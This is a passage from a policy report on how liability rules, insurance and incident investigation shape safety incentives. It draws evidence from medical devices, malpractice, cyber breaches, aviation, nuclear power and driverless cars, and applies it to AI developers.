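Counting payments alone would miss this difference. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham, 2007) examined more than 100,000 malpractice settlements and found that both kinds of reform reduced the number of payments each year. Currie and MacLeod's result suggests that a law's effect on AI safety could depend less on the total liability it creates than on whether the party that could have prevented the failure is the one that pays.

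### What lawsuits do to new products

The studies of pollution and hospitals provide little evidence on whether liability leads firms to discover better precautions. Research on product makers provides more, mostly from counts of new products and patents.

Medical devices provide the most detailed evidence. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a working paper published in a journal in 2026, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, which combined 215,483 cases into 37 large proceedings. The researchers compared how often a firm applied to sell new devices of the type being litigated, such as hip implants, during the litigation and at other times. They used device types that nobody had sued over to control for general trends.

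In a typical year without litigation, a firm had about a 37% chance of filing at least one application for a new device of that type. During litigation, which usually lasted about seven years, the chance fell to about 22%. Competitors that made the same type of device also slowed by about half as much. Neither group introduced fewer devices of other types. The defendants returned to their old rate around the second year after the litigation ended.

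The devices they did introduce seem to have been safer. Devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many people used each device, so lower sales could explain some of the drop in reports. They also identified safety-related patents by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "failure" and "error". During litigation, these patents made up a larger share of the firms' patents on the kinds of device involved, and the share returned to normal afterwards. This is evidence that the firms did more research on safety, though it doesn't show that they tested more.

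Firms delayed selling safer devices they had already invented partly because a redesign can help persuade a jury that the original was defective. Some states restrict this use of a redesign, but victims' lawyers can find other ways to exploit it, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that firms worry about it. The timing fits their account. New products returned when the litigation ended, whether it had been short or long. If firms had only been waiting for engineers to finish a safer design, new products should have returned after roughly the same number of years in every case. Meanwhile, patients had to rely on older devices. Theory predicts that firms will avoid creating evidence against themselves, and the timing is unusually good statistical evidence that the fear of doing so affects safety decisions.

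Lawsuits are not random, so something else could have caused the slowdown. For example, a device that was already failing might have attracted lawsuits and also led its maker to lose interest in it. To address this problem, Galasso and Luo used two quirks of regulation that made some devices easier to sue over than others.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally publishes the reports it receives of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. From 1999 to 2019, however, it let makers of about 100 types of device send some reports in bulk to a separate, unpublished database. That database received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. More public reports made litigation more likely. When the number of public reports was held constant, additional unpublished reports had no effect on the likelihood of litigation, presumably because lawyers could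 not see them.

The other was *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from most lawsuits under state law. Lawsuits over those devices fell relative to those over other high-risk devices. In both cases, more lawsuits resulting from the quirk went with fewer new products, which makes it more likely that the litigation itself caused the slowdown.

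The hidden database suggests that a public register of AI incidents would make lawsuits more likely, which would give developers a reason to report as little as they could. Device makers apparently did not use the hidden database to hide their worst cases. The FDA's rules kept deaths out of it, and makers with more serious incidents filed fewer hidden reports. But device makers were choosing where to send a report, and that choice is less tempting to abuse than the choice of whether to investigate.

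### Expected lawsuits and frightened suppliers

Firms may respond differently to the prospect of a lawsuit than to an actual one, and two studies link greater expected liability to more innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research and development. Galasso and Luo describe the correlation as strong. The study was not a natural experiment, though, and firms that make complicated, dangerous products may have both high insurance costs and large research budgets. In an earlier study (2017), Galasso and Luo compared states over time and found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Apparently, doctors who expect to pay for injuries want equipment that prevents them.

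*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports a different result for suppliers of materials for medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer and had far more money. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Other suppliers saw that they could face enormous claims over products they had neither designed nor tested, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

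The researchers left out jaw and breast implants and compared patents for all other implants with patents for other medical devices. In their 2019 draft, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. Implant patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. DuPont's own research on polymers did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

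The draft names AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because many small companies depend on a few suppliers of general-purpose technology. A model developer might refuse to serve medical start-ups if each brought little revenue and a large risk of lawsuits. Patients would lose any useful products those start-ups would have built, but might also avoid some injuries. Galasso and Luo valued the lost implants at at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not estimate how many people they would have harmed.

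The comparison is weaker where the supplier can make the product safer. DuPont could do little about how Vitek designed a jaw implant, but an AI developer can test its model on medical questions before a start-up builds a product on it. An exemption like the one Congress gave to suppliers would remove one reason to run those tests.

### Users who can no longer sue

Until 1994, the owners and passengers of small planes could sue the manufacturer over a plane built decades earlier. In the early 1980s, a typical manufacturer faced up to 900 lawsuits a year. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. By 2001, a typical manufacturer faced about 80 lawsuits a year, and companies that had stopped making small planes because of lawsuits had started again.

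*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the end of liability made an accident 13.6% less likely. The manufacturers had designed these planes long before the law and could not change them, so he and Helland attribute the improvement to pilots and owners, who took fewer risks once they could no longer expect compensation.

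Most of the improvement came from modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions. According to Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft, owners retired old planes sooner and flew them much less at night, when crashes are more likely to be fatal. The researchers also tested whether planes became safer at age 18 for some unrelated reason, by analyzing the data as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no significant effect. A narrower comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, showed a similar fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

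The method measures the effect on users and deliberately excludes anything manufacturers might do, so the findings don't show that manufacturers' liability makes planes more dangerous overall. Over a longer period, manufacturers might design planes less carefully if they knew that their liability would end. De Chiara and colleagues' model likewise predicts that users check an AI's advice more carefully if they bear the cost of a mistake.

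Pilots are well placed to respond in this way because they train for years, know which conditions are dangerous, and risk their lives on every flight. The man who asked a chatbot about his sore calf probably had no idea who would be liable for a bad answer, and could not have recognised one without medical knowledge. A doctor who uses AI at work is more like a pilot. Accidents were also frequent enough, with 1,778 in the sample in 1993 alone, for the researchers to detect a change of this size.

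### Few firms, fast products and new hazards

A similar study of AI developers would be very difficult. Akey and Appel studied 6,953 parent companies, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Those companies also sell much the same model everywhere. If California changed its liability rule, developers would probably also adjust the model that people use in Texas, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

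Researchers could compare uses of AI instead of firms, as Galasso and Luo compared types of device. They might ask whether developers improve medical answers more than legal ones after a series of lawsuits about medical advice. This comparison would still be imprecise, because retraining a model to be more careful about medicine can change how it answers other questions.

AI products also change much faster than medical devices. A device maker can delay a redesign for seven years and keep selling the old version, but an AI model would be obsolete by then, so its developer is less likely to hold back a new model because of a lawsuit. The developer could still avoid recording why it changed the model. Slow courts also weaken deterrence. If a start-up discounts future money at 20% a year, a $1 million payment seven years away is worth about $280,000 to it today, and its engineers may have replaced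 the model several times before then.

A more serious limit of this evidence is that AI's hazards are new. The studies of pollution, drilling and flying show whether liability gets people to use precautions they already know about, since drillers knew how to plug a well and pilots knew that flying at night was dangerous. The safety patents are an exception, but device makers filed them after large numbers of patients had reported injuries and hired lawyers, so the patents are evidence that firms study a hazard once it has led to lawsuits. None of these studies measured whether firms looked for hazards that had not yet hurt anyone, as a developer would have to do to find a one-in-a-million failure early.

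Liability may also affect catastrophes differently from frequent harms. Most of the firms in these studies could pay for a typical injury or spill, but few companies could pay for a catastrophe. The small drillers in Texas could not pay even for ordinary environmental damage, and their record improved only when the state made them insure against it.

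## How organisations and their insurers investigate failures under threat of lawsuits

In the weeks after a failure, an organisation has to decide how hard to look for the cause and whether to write it down. Counts of spills and injuries don't capture these decisions, but researchers have asked the people involved about them, most thoroughly in cybersecurity and medicine. People in the two fields gave nearly opposite answers.

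### Data breaches

After a cyberattack, a company usually needs specialists to work out how the attackers got in and how to keep them out. In the United States, it often calls a lawyer first. Many cyber insurance policies include a hotline answered by a law firm. The lawyer then hires the investigators, largely to gain the protection of privilege, the rule that lets a party withhold certain communications, especially those with lawyers, from the other side in a lawsuit. If the investigators report to the company's IT department, victims can probably demand the report in discovery. If they report to a lawyer who needs their findings to give legal advice, the company can argue that the report is privileged. A related rule protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

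*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers asked about written reports always encouraged investigators to produce one, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

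Lawyers became warier of written reports after courts ordered the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's to hand over their investigators' reports. One lawyer used written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% of the time afterwards.

When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether a report could describe a particular server as vulnerable. Lawyers especially dislike written recommendations, because if investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of its next breach can ask about the other six.

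Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's defences had been good. Several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if the defences had been extremely poor or a lawsuit was likely. Companies are therefore least likely to document the failures they could learn most from.

The threat of lawsuits seems to have had less effect on tests that companies run before any breach, such as paying someone to try to break into their systems. Courts rarely treat the results as privileged, but most interviewees thought the tests were so useful that companies seldom avoided them for this reason. Lawyers did tone down some results, and one told testers who had found terrible problems to leave their report as a draft. The smaller effect on tests fits the theory that firms have more reason to avoid investigating an incident than to avoid an equally revealing test. An AI developer that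 feared lawsuits might likewise keep running its standard tests but write down less about individual failures.

It is less clear how much the missing reports harm security. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that IT staff use written reports to get funding for improvements, and that people who heard an oral briefing may leave the company before anyone acts on it. One said it was impractical to read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Many lawyers thought oral briefings were enough and dismissed some written recommendations as boilerplate or marketing. Both groups had a professional interest in the matter, since investigators sell further services and lawyers owe their leading role partly to privilege.

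In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews and presented such claims as opinions. They did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches. They recruited some participants through referrals, did not record how many people declined, and spoke mainly to outside lawyers rather than companies' own general counsel. But they reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. The interviews are therefore good evidence that lawyers limit written findings, but much weaker evidence that this leads to more breaches.

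Law firms still advise clients to plan for privilege. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* tells companies that structuring an investigation correctly from the start can greatly improve their chances of keeping it privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigators' work whether or not a lawyer is involved, so that companies could stop organising investigations around lawyers. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence about each breach. Hospitals already have a version of this arrangement.

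### Hospitals and police departments

Joanna Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, tested a belief long held by many doctors and safety experts, that malpractice suits make hospitals secretive. She used 35 interviews and a survey of people who manage risk and safety in hospitals. Of the 413 survey respondents, 86% said their hospital often or sometimes looked for safety lessons in new claims, 81% in evidence from discovery, and 76% in the files of finished cases.

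The risk managers Schwartz interviewed typically first checked whether the hospital already knew about the incident. If it didn't, they tried to find out why nobody had reported it. They then reviewed the medical records, interviewed the staff and looked for anything that still needed fixing. Lawsuits can reveal a lot because hospitals' own systems miss many incidents. Schwartz cites a study of three large hospitals known for their safety work, in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of harmful events.

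Claims have been most useful in anaesthesia. In 1983 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to collect the files of closed malpractice claims, which contained medical records, testimony and expert reviews. Each file was an incident investigation funded by the litigation. A single hospital would have seen too few anaesthesia accidents to recognise a pattern, but researchers who read files from many hospitals could identify common causes. About ten years later, the error rate had fallen to one in 200,000 administrations, from between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000. Better monitoring equipment spread during the same years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the project.

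Schwartz also gives reasons to doubt that fear of lawsuits keeps doctors quiet about mistakes. Doctors in New Zealand, where injured patients receive compensation without proving fault, report almost as few of their errors as American doctors do. Specialists who rarely face lawsuits don't report more than those who often do, and confidential reporting systems receive about as few reports as others. If fear of lawsuits is not the cause, changing the liability rule would not by itself make people open about failures, because embarrassment, habit and loyalty to colleagues would remain.

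Her survey has serious limits. Only about 8% of the people who received it replied, and they may have been unusually interested in safety. They also described their own work, and a manager who "sometimes" reviews claims may learn little from them. A few interviewees said they avoided detailed discussion of open cases because the other side might obtain it. One of their hospitals had recently joined a federal scheme that keeps safety analyses confidential, and its risk manager expected to speak more freely. A manager at another hospital in the scheme said this had already happened there.

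This protection may explain much of the difference between hospitals and companies that suffer data breaches. State laws protect hospitals' internal reviews of errors to varying degrees, so staff can write down what went wrong without handing the analysis to the patient's lawyer. The patient can still obtain medical records, question the staff under oath and hire an expert.

Police departments face many lawsuits too, but few learn from them. *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz's 2010 study of 26 law enforcement agencies, found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits against their officers. Some departments deliberately ignored information from the suits. Others tried to collect it but lost it through technical problems, mistakes and sabotage by employees.

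Joanna Schwartz (2015) argues in *Introspection Through Litigation* that an organisation learns from lawsuits only if it wants to improve, believes that lawsuits contain useful information and has people to analyse them. Hospitals generally meet these conditions, but most police departments don't. Courts already let victims sue a city whose police failed to investigate citizens' complaints. In *Monell's Untapped Potential*, Schwartz (2025) urges victims to bring similar claims against cities whose police disregard earlier lawsuits, to make such inattention expensive.

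AI developers have people who could analyse a lawsuit, but their engineers can learn from a case only if the company's lawyers share what they find. The cybersecurity interviews suggest that many lawyers would prefer not to share it.

### Admitting mistakes to patients

In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what had happened, and apologise and offer compensation if its care had been unreasonable. It still defended care it considered reasonable, so the programme kept the negligence standard but applied it without waiting for a court.

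*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared claims from before and after the program was introduced, covering the years 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

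Lawsuits fell by about 65%, and the average cost of liability fell by more than half. However, the study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years. The person who ran the programme also co-wrote the study. The hospital system employed its own doctors and insured itself, so unlike many hospitals, it could admit fault without first persuading an outside insurer or an independent surgeon.

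A later study of Massachusetts hospitals by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) did use comparison hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals that adopted a similar programme and worsened at none. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that honesty about errors causes a large increase in claims, at least in medicine. Neither shows how many injuries the programmes prevented.

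A hospital injury usually has one victim, though, so admitting it settles one claim. If an AI developer admits that a flaw in its model caused an injury, everyone who received the same bad advice may have a claim. Michigan's results are therefore more encouraging for isolated errors than for flaws that affect every user.

### Lawsuits that led to car recalls

In 2010, Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart the ignition switch and found that its internal parts differed from those in a replacement switch with the same part number. GM had changed the design years earlier without changing the number. The old switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began its recall in February 2014,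 and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Federal regulators had missed the defect by looking at totals. In 2007 an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in these cars. A panel reviewed the complaints and crash data, saw no trend that distinguished the cars from similar models, and declined to open an investigation. The engineer later found the defect by taking one switch apart.

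*The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined this recall and others, including those of Takata's exploding airbags. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for people's right to sue, reports that recalls following litigation were on average four times larger than others and mostly involved more dangerous defects. This doesn't show that lawsuits made the recalls larger, because lawyers prefer cases with many badly injured clients and would tend to sue over the worst defects anyway. The case histories are better evidence because they show lawyers finding facts that regulators, and sometimes the manufacturer, didn't have.

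GM's own conduct was closer to what Schwarcz and colleagues heard about data breaches. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. In a 2008 presentation, the company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". The legal system that gave the Meltons' lawyer a reason to investigate thus also discouraged GM's employees from keeping records.

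The engineer in the Melton case could buy a replacement switch and take it apart. Outsiders can test an AI model in a similar way, but only while the developer still offers the version that caused the harm, and they can't examine its weights unless the developer has released them. To investigate a withdrawn chatbot this way, a victim's expert would need a court to order access.

### Air crashes

In aviation, the investigators who look for an accident's causes have no part in deciding who pays. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets international rules for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning "blame or liability". It also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes.

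In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation of an airline accident. It invites the airline and the manufacturers to send technical experts, but it doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent them. The final report sets out the facts, the board's analysis and the probable cause, and federal law bars anyone from using any part of it as evidence in a suit for damages.

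Victims' families can't read the NTSB's conclusion to a jury, but they can still use a lot of other evidence. The NTSB distinguishes the board's report from its investigators' factual reports, which families can use in court. Investigators can testify about what they observed, though not about their opinions of the cause. Families can also demand maintenance records and emails from the airline and manufacturers, question employees under oath and hire their own experts.

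On most international flights, families also have less need to prove fault. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is strictly liable for proven damages of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (about $200,000) per passenger. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving it was not negligent.

Flying has become extremely safe under these rules, but licensing is also strict, aircraft have improved, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. No comparable country has tried modern aviation without separate investigations, so nobody can say how much the investigations contribute to safety. One weakness of the arrangement is that the airline and manufacturer help with the investigation and can influence it, while the victims' experts cannot take part.

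Applying the NTSB model to AI would take more than a ban on using an investigator's reports in court. Airliner crashes are public, and the NTSB can take custody of the wreckage. When a chatbot gives fatal advice, the developer may be the only one able to connect the death to a wider flaw. An independent investigator would need a way to learn about the incident and the power to obtain the logs and the model. Otherwise, there would be very little for the ban to protect.

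### Nuclear plants and their insurers

Nuclear power combines several of the rules in this debate. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 directs the cost of an accident to the plant's operator and then caps it. Victims can still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance pays for anyone who is liable, so suppliers have little to fear. In a sufficiently serious accident, the operator also gives up defences such as having taken reasonable care, and its liability becomes strict. (Federal regulators decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not serious enough.)

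Compensation for a US nuclear accident comes from two layers of funding. Since January 2024, the operator of a large reactor has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance per site, bought from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If damages exceed that, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge if needed for legal costs, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle damages above that total. In 2024 it extended the system to 2065.

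If an accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million, the operators would pay between $15 billion and $16 billion as a second layer, and about $34 billion would have no guaranteed source. A company with one reactor would owe the same amount, about $158 million, whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants, but the second layer gives it no extra reason to be careful with its own.

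A nuclear operator that has an accident may lose a reactor worth billions and its licence to run its other reactors. Operators must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. Most buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. The insurers therefore have a lot of their own money at risk. They inspect plants, model risks and rate operators' safety, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

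Critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants fell more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. They probably did help, but the fall doesn't show what insurers would achieve alone, because federal inspectors work at every plant and, after Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own institute to review operators.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout thinks a similar insurer could improve the safety of frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from policies he recommends. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

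Insurance normally gives a firm less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than offset this effect if the firm was already taking too little care and the insurer can correct that. Insurers can make a firm more careful by inspecting it, charging it more for greater risks or refusing to cover it unless it meets a safety standard.

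Trout sees many reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care. They are racing for a huge market, they can't pay for the worst disasters, and their founders tend to be optimists. Their competitors also benefit from their safety research. If a $30 million research project would reduce expected losses by $10 million at each of five developers, none of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $50 million. Trout compares this to the history of fire insurers, who paid for safety improvements that protected whole neighbourhoods.

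He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers can punish a developer for everyday failures by leaving, but victims who never used the product can't. He prefers a mutual insurer that covers the few leading developers for catastrophic risks, combined with clear no-fault liability. He doesn't expect this to happen by itself and suggests that governments may have to require it.

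Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect much less, based on their study of cybersecurity insurance. For years, insurers had little information about attacks because most companies didn't have to report them. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue and industry. Companies that improved their security often paid no less. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many doubled or tripled their premiums.

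Insurers also failed to learn which precautions worked, partly because of lawyers they had supplied. One of the largest American cyber insurers told Woods and colleagues that it saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Most lawyers thought giving an insurer a written report could weaken the claim to privilege, and most insurers accepted this because a lawsuit would cost them money too. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise focus on limiting liability instead of harm.

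Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed to require protections such as two-factor authentication. He adds that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them, which they could not do with nuclear plants. He agrees that only new laws requiring disclosure and clarifying liability can stop lawyers from suppressing findings.

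Cheap testing can help insurers price everyday failures. An insurer could run 10,000 conversations, estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong prices and set premiums accordingly. This works poorly for the catastrophes where Trout expects insurers to be most useful, because they may be too rare to appear in the test. If none of the 10,000 conversations produced a catastrophic failure, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher than one in a million. Schwarcz and Wolff draw a similar distinction, saying that insurers may do well with driverless cars because they crash in public and often enough to produce data.

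Trout replies that insurers can price rare disasters better than one might think. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. The example is impressive, but few serious nuclear accidents have occurred to check the estimate against. The insurers also already had engineers who understood how a reactor fails, whereas nobody understands advanced AI models that well.

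He also argues that premiums can help even if they don't depend on how careful each developer is. If a developer pays more as more people use its model, it has a reason to grow more slowly. But these premiums would not encourage investigation, because a developer that spent $5 million studying strange failures would pay the same premium as one that ignored them.

The insurer would have to demand those studies as a condition of cover. A mutual could do this better than competing insurers, who might lose customers to a less demanding rival. But developers would hesitate to send it written accounts of their worst failures if victims could obtain them, so those accounts would probably need legal protection like that for hospitals' safety reviews. The mutual would also need a lot of its own money at stake, because a low limit on its payouts would weaken its incentives just as a liability cap weakens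 a developer's.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence about what ordinary insurers would do, since it comes from cyber insurance, which resembles AI insurance in its poor data and fast-changing risks. Trout's proposal differs enough from ordinary insurance that this evidence doesn't refute it, but the proposal's best precedent, nuclear power, also had a strong regulator.

### What insurers now cover

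Businesses' existing insurance may pay for some AI accidents because nobody thought to exclude them, but insurers have begun to add exclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professionals. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

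Start-ups including AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch are competing to offer dedicated AI cover. Some of these policies depend on aggregate testing. The *Financial Times* described an Armilla policy, sold through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy rewards a business for monitoring average performance. It might pay nothing for a single disastrous answer if the average hadn't changed, so the insurer has little reason to find out why that answer occurred.

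The liability rule also affects the price of insurance. In an abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, Geistfeld argues that strict liability would make people pay twice for some of the same protection. A patient whose health insurance already covers her treatment would also pay, through higher prices, for the developer's insurance against the same bills. Strict liability could then leave consumers worse off unless it improved safety enough to outweigh the extra cost.

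The leading developers can't buy as much insurance as they want. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Trout writes that insurers have balked at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic face, which concern far smaller harms than the catastrophes he has in mind. Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives. Trout would not let developers use captives to meet an insurance requirement, because a company's own subsidiary is in no position to inspect it.

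## Driverless cars: judging the whole fleet or the single crash

Driverless cars have traveled hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and investigators have reconstructed some of the worst crashes in detail. No other AI system has so long a record of both overall performance and individual failures, and insurers lack such data for chatbots. Lawyers have argued for years about whether the fleet's record or the single crash should decide if a driverless car is defective.

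### Three ways to decide who pays

Suppose a driverless fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 80 crashes that injure someone, while human drivers on the same streets would have 400. In 78 of the 80, a careful driver could not have done better, usually because somebody else ran a red light or hit the car from behind. In the other two, the driverless car hit a parked ambulance that had its lights flashing.

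A court could call the software defective only if the whole fleet does worse than a benchmark, such as human drivers. It could instead ask of each crash whether a careful driver would have avoided it. Or the law could drop the idea of a defect and make the company pay for everything. If each crash costs $500,000, the company's position is:

| Rule | Crashes it pays for | Yearly bill | Saving from fixing the ambulance fault |
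|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet must beat human drivers | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Car must do what a careful driver would | 2 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Company always pays | 80 | $40 million | $1 million |

Under the fleet test, the company has no legal reason to fix the ambulance fault, even if the fix is nearly free. Strict liability gives it a reason to fix the fault, as the careful-driver test does, and also a reason to try to prevent the other 78 crashes, perhaps by training the car to avoid people who run red lights.

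Mark Geistfeld argued in 2017 that driverless cars should be judged as a fleet. The same software controls every car, so the fleet in effect has a single driver, which can be judged only by all of its driving. Geistfeld would treat the software as reasonably safe if testing before launch showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, and could do this by disclosing what an insurer would charge per year to cover the car. It would then not be liable for a crash in which the system was fully functioning, but it would remain strictly liable for broken hardware and programming errors.

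A developer under this rule would focus on its fleet's crash rate before launch. Someone would still have to investigate individual crashes, because the rule treats a programming error differently from a system that has no such error but drives badly near ambulances. These are hard to tell apart when software learned to drive from data, because no programmer wrote the faulty instruction.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin (not the Wagner who wrote about toxic products), would also ask whether the fleet causes too many accidents overall. He rejects comparing the car with a careful human driver in the same situation, because computers and people make different mistakes. His test would make a developer keep counting accidents after launch. Its effect depends on the benchmark courts use. If they compared every fleet with human drivers, a company whose fleet passed would have no legal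 reason to improve it. If they compared each fleet with the safest rival, the cars of every company except the safest would count as defective.

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a fund, paid for by manufacturers, to compensate people injured in accidents involving highly automated vehicles. The fund would start once such vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, and injured people would no longer have to prove a defect. A developer would then have reason to measure the cost of every injury, whoever caused the crash. The strength of that incentive would depend on how the fund divided its costs among manufacturers. If it charged by market share, a company with 10% of the market that saved $1 million by fixing the ambulance fault would keep only $100,000 of the savings. Victims would also have no need to find out why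 a crash happened, so the company and any regulator would have to investigate.

The main argument against judging crashes one at a time is that preventing one kind can cause more of another. A car that brakes for every ambiguous shape will hit fewer ambulances but get rear-ended more often. Courts that each saw only one of these kinds of crash would want opposite changes to the braking. Fleet data covers both kinds, so it can show which setting hurts fewer people.

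Judging a driverless car by its whole fleet's record makes sense when preventing one crash would cause others, but some faults involve no such trade-off. A surgeon with the lowest death rate in the city is still negligent if she leaves a sponge inside a patient. It would make more sense for a court to ask whether some available change would have prevented the crash without causing more harm elsewhere, which is close to the reasonable-alternative-design test for ordinary products. The court would need an incident investigation to find that change, and fleet data or simulation to check its side effects.

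### One flagrant act as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would let a single incident count for more as evidence in lawsuits over general-purpose AI models. His proposal borrows from an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if the victim can't say how. Many American states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

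He defines an AI malfunction in two ways: as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, and as behaviour that violates a clear, concrete expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, or that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his family is plotting to murder him, meets both definitions. After such a malfunction, the victim would need no further evidence of carelessness to get the case to a jury. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it had been careful.

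The reasoning is that a malfunction this bad suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan also gives a practical reason, which is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses because so many outside experts have ties to the leading developers.

Judging each incident separately gives developers a reason to examine behaviour that a fleet average hides. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in ten million, eliminating the problem raises the share of safe conversations from 99.99999% to 100%. No developer would fund that work just to improve the average, but one might if each such conversation could lead to a jury trial.

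Less obvious failures are harder to judge individually. The chatbot gave the man with the sore calf a wrong answer of a kind that doctors also give. The answer doesn't resemble a crime, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether it violated a concrete expectation. If a new version of the chatbot missed 3% of blood clots instead of 2%, each miss would look like an ordinary mistake, and people could tell that the chatbot had got worse only by counting the misses.

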